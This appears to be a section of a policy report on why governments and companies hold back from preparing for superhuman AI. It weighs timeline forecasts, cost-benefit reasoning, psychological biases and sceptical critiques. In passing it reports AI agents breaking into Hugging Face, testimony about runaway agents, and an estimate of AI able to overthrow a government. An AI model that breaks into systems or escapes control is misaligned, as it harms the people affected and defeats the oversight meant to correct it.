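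| Main cost of acting | Switching to substitutes | Paying for staff and supplies in quiet years | Slower progress and lower profits, as well as the cost of oversight |

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, just as only a few made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments trying to limit frontier AI could also copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to countries that accept inspections. But DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, while an AI company that holds back its most capable model has no substitute that would earn as much. A government that limited AI would also be giving up military and economic power.

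Preparing for the effects of superhuman AI is like preparing for a pandemic, because nobody knows when either will come. Governments would need to keep paying model testers, updating emergency plans and maintaining benefit systems after news coverage faded, through years in which nothing went badly wrong.

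## Doubt, disagreement and the case that institutions are right to hold back

Funding preparation through years when nothing goes wrong makes sense only if the danger is likely enough or bad enough, and many well-informed people doubt that it is. If they are right, some of what looks like neglect is good judgement. Competition, lobbying and slow procedures may stop institutions from acting on a warning they believe, but institutions may also hold back because they doubt the warning or think ordinary measures are enough.

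### Forecasts more than a decade apart

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

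Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of AI contributing that much by November at less than 4%.

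Lifland and colleagues projected from there in several ways, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's reports about itself. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the public version. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models later that month and found only a small increase in their rate of progress.

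The forecasts have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed. Three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters are right to change their minds when evidence arrives, but an official planning a budget can fairly ask whether the date will move again by next spring.

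Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even Erdil's date has moved closer since 2025, when he expected 2045 or later in an episode of the same podcast titled *AGI is still 30 years away*.

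Others fall between the two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) that a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow a government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

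| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better at AI research than any human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI better at AI research than any human team | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
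| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. AI could take over research at a few companies many years before it could do every job in the economy, so Erdil's forecast of 2040 does not directly contradict a forecast about research in 2027. The two forecasts for the period before 2029 are a better comparison. One is a one-in-five chance, and the other is somewhat more than one in two.

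Experts also disagree with each other and with the public. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median risk of disaster of 5%, but Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. A Pew survey published in April 2025 put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 American adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate too little. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, which may have changed the answers.

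### Why the experts do not converge

An official might reasonably wait for the experts to agree, though the best evidence suggests that this could take a very long time. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the probability at 5%, and the median AI expert put it at 25%.

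To help the two groups learn from each other, the organisers circulated everyone's arguments and rewarded participants for predicting the other side's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' had not moved. The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed and had each spend 20 to 80 hours over two months summarising the other side's case until the other side was satisfied. Their forecasts did not converge either.

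The *Asterisk* article doubts that growth will explode, but describes the arguments on both sides as weak. An economic model can produce explosive growth or business as usual depending on a few assumptions that nobody can yet check, so people rely on their own experience of how fast the world changes. If that is right, more debate will not settle the question, though new measurements might. METR's report changed several forecasters' views more in a week than the tournament's participants changed theirs in months.

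### What a divided forecast justifies

A divided forecast still allows an official to compare measures. Dividing what a measure costs by the loss it would prevent if superhuman AI arrived gives the probability at which it breaks even:

break-even probability = cost ÷ loss prevented

Suppose an emergency plan with trained staff costs $100 million and would prevent $50 billion of damage, while a long pause costs $600 billion in lost output and would prevent $2 trillion of damage. The plan is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 0.2%, and the pause if the chance is above 30%. With these invented figures, Erdil and Kokotajlo should both want the emergency plan, and only Kokotajlo should want the pause. Their actual positions are close to this. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but Patel reports that both think civilisation needs a plan that makes sense, and that the United States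 should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary.

So uncertainty is a good argument for cheap measures and a much weaker one for expensive ones. People who want a pause can reply that the possible loss is far larger than $2 trillion. But if the calculation includes extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any cost, and sceptics distrust calculations that lead to this result. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection has little force against the emergency plan, because an official only needs to believe that the chance is at least one in five hundred.

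Institutions also risk more than money when they act. A power to shut down AI models may be cheap to create, but it could do great harm if a government used it to punish its critics.

Waiting has some value because each month brings better evidence. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, so if legislators waited until 2028 for proof, the law could take effect too late. Under a test Mowshowitz proposes, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, and equally bad if it depends on something dramatic happening that year.

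### Growth, distance and other people's calm

Many officials have never done such a calculation, and psychologists have found reasons why a warning about AI might not prompt one.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Most people gave answers less than a tenth of that. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a minister's year-old impression of AI will be badly out of date.

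This bias probably helps to explain why few voters put AI near the top of their concerns. It is a poor explanation for the forecasts of budget offices, because their economists work with compound growth every day. Knowing about the bias also does not show that a trend will continue, since exponential growth can end, as it does in an epidemic when there are too few people left to infect.

Psychological distance is the feeling that something is far away in time, in space or in likelihood. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested one of its effects in 1998 by asking students to choose between assignments. Students favoured an easy but dull assignment when the work was due soon, but gave more weight to interest and worried less about difficulty when it was two months off. Similarly, people may support a ban on superintelligence as a general aim, then object once a bill specifies the tax or the lost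 investment. This would fit the polls on banning superintelligence, though respondents may also have expected the ban to cost them nothing.

The third mechanism is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person is privately worried, sees that everybody else looks calm, and concludes that there is no reason to worry. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in just 38% of the groups, even though any of the three could have done so.

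Members of Congress are in a similar position when they judge a danger partly by whether their colleagues are alarmed. But colleagues are sometimes calm because there is no danger. An official with no technical training who follows the majority of experts is often acting sensibly, even though an observer couldn't tell this apart from pluralistic ignorance.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment in an essay of October 2017, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The argument runs as follows:

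1. A fire alarm is not especially good evidence of a fire, and smoke under the door is better. Its main use is to make it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.
2. Major inventions can seem distant even to the people about to make them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later.
3. People who say it is too early to worry about AGI seldom name an event that would change their minds. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists made suggestions, and AI made unexpected progress on one of them within months.
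4. No development before AGI will therefore count as an agreed alarm. Anyone who waits for one will wait until it is too late.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 a warning shot, but two months later the president was calling the danger a hoax. Although the breach was the best candidate so far, it was not a warning shot in the strict sense, because there was no agreement on what it meant.

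Still, people did react. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists reactions in September, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation and METR's testimony to the Senate about runaway agents. Mowshowitz calls the change a "preference cascade". The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why regimes that seem secure can fall within weeks. People hide an unpopular opinion until a few others express it, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that the cascade was still strong, though opponents were trying to stop it by attacking the people and groups associated with AI safety. He wants the cascade to succeed, so his account is not neutral. But company heads endorsed a slowdown quickly after Amodei did, which suggests that some had held back until a rival spoke.

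METR's November report served as an alarm for a much smaller group. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated in one model's documentation that progress was at least 1.5 times faster. Many specialists changed their forecasts only after METR confirmed something similar, and Mowshowitz asks why they had needed to hear it from METR. Yudkowsky's theory suggests that METR made the claim respectable to believe. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares and had reason to exaggerate, so confirmation by outsiders was real evidence.

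An institution can also define a warning threshold in advance. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which applies if the company observes or expects its overall progress to run at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Even with a written definition, people disagreed for several days about whether the threshold had been met, and most people outside the field did not hear about Anthropic's announcement.

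### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for restraint is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI is important but object to treating it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They compare it to electricity and the internet. Both took decades to transform society, and people directed the change through ordinary laws and institutions.

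Electricity shows why it might take so long. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because after a better model is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then hospitals, courts and companies have to reorganise their work and satisfy themselves that the product is safe.

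Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They argue that few people take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the human bottlenecks that delay its effects. In their account, AI executives often take only the power seriously, as do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the models as the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of existing professions and procedures take only the bottlenecks seriously.

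Their example is medicine. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that drugs still need years of clinical trials. The sceptic is right about the trials, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to depend on keeping them aligned or out of the wrong hands. They want resilience to become central, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and mistakes. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is more resilient to a cyberattack, whoever launches it. Such measures are useful under nearly every forecast, and they do not concentrate power in the few companies or agencies that would control a restricted technology.

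On this view, a government need not plan a pause, but most of the inaction is still unjustified because few institutions have carried out the "serious reforms" that Kapoor and colleagues say are necessary. Their argument does not support a legislature that neither restrains frontier AI nor pays to repair insecure software.

### If AI does the research

People who expect AI to automate AI research reply that most of these bottlenecks do not apply inside an AI company. A new drug needs patients, doctors and a regulator's approval, while a better way of training models needs computers and people, or AI systems, to devise and test it. Kokotajlo argues that once AI does all the research, its present weaknesses will disappear fairly quickly, including its need for far more data than a person to learn something. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that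 today's models cannot do all white-collar work, and has argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn holds them back, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

The disagreement turns on whether such progress would feed itself when the supply of computer chips is fixed. In a simple model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then:

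time for the next doubling of research = time for the last one × 2^(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, and the explosion ends as progress slows.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make *r* smaller. Naam adds that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. METR, by contrast, reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic blacked out the analysis, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most here.

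Tests of open-ended research favour the sceptics for now. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where it cannot. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years.

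Another weakness in the argument from slow adoption is that bottlenecks delay careful users most. A hospital may take five years to approve an AI system, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody having to adopt them first. Institutions could therefore slow the benefits of AI much more than they slow attacks.

### The case from suspicion

Other critics think the warnings themselves deserve scrutiny. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls talk of superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, and argues that by describing a danger only experts understand, they make themselves indispensable, attract investment and present public deliberation as a luxury. O'Sullivan argues that the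 usual forecast of AGI within five to twenty years suits them too, because it is near enough to justify spending now and distant enough to delay accountability.

O'Sullivan argues that governments neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and the poorly paid workers who view violent material so that chatbots can learn to filter it. Biden's executive order, Britain's AI institute and part of the EU's AI Act all focus on future systems.

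In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the field's name has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a funding proposal in the 1950s, and that it has never referred to one coherent set of technologies.

O'Sullivan is right about the incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing share sales while they warned of disaster, and the White House Accord left companies to police themselves, much as O'Sullivan would predict. But the theory fits other facts badly. If fear of superintelligence helped the whole industry, its largest political fund, Leading the Future, would be spreading that fear. Instead, the fund has spent tens of millions of dollars to secure light regulation. Amodei has asked for legal speed limits, which is hard to describe as a bid for minimal regulation. Superintelligence has not crowded out all other subjects,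 either. Most of the EU's AI Act deals with uses of existing AI, and the voters who restricted data centres were thinking mainly of electricity and water.

More importantly, a warning can be true even when the people giving it profit from it, as when a smoke detector company warns about house fires.

It also matters that some of the warnings came from people who had something to lose by giving them. Kokotajlo explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that he left OpenAI in April 2024 after gradually losing hope that it would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, though at 75 and already wealthy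 he risked less. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Christiano called for a pause while sitting on the board of a company that a pause would hurt.

People who make sacrifices for their beliefs are sincere, but they may still be wrong. Many of them also know one another well. Mother Jones notes, for example, that Christiano is married to Cotra. People in a small circle with the same friends and assumptions can make the same mistakes.

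Suspicion of AI companies justifies supervising them more closely, whatever they say about the future. Parts of the American left have instead treated it as a reason not to examine the technology. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of writers who dismiss language models as programs that guess the next word and treat the question of what AI may become as settled. O'Sullivan does not go that far. His proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, which many of the people he criticises would welcome.

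### Failed predictions

Institutions also have reason to doubt AI researchers' predictions because some have been wrong before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and much of the funding disappeared. Officials who ignored predictions of thinking machines lost very little over the next two decades.

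There have been more recent false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI has become good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists.

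O'Sullivan argues that the predicted date for human-level AI always recedes. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) also observed that predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. But their own survey is now evidence against that pattern. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about 550 people when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, nearly thirty years away. If the date had kept receding at that distance, forecasters would now be predicting about 2054. Instead Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, predicts 2040 for full automation, which is a harder goal.

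Experts have also underestimated AI progress. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, about four in five of 123 participants thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

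Kokotajlo's record is better than most. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that nearly all of it was correct through early 2025. He wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected. The article's author was working with him when it was written. Kokotajlo's success with one forecast also doesn't guarantee that his later ones will be accurate.

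This history justifies distrusting any exact date, whether near or distant. It is a weaker reason to ignore the warnings altogether, because the early failed forecasts were about machines that could do almost nothing useful, while present forecasts start from systems that already do much of the work at AI companies.

False alarms are also harmful. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado warnings and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, officials may ignore the next warning, even if the forecast was only a year or two early. Legislators can reduce that risk by tying emergency rules to a measured trigger, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, instead of to a date. A limit on automated research with such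 a trigger would already be law if Kokotajlo is right, and it would impose little burden if Erdil is right.
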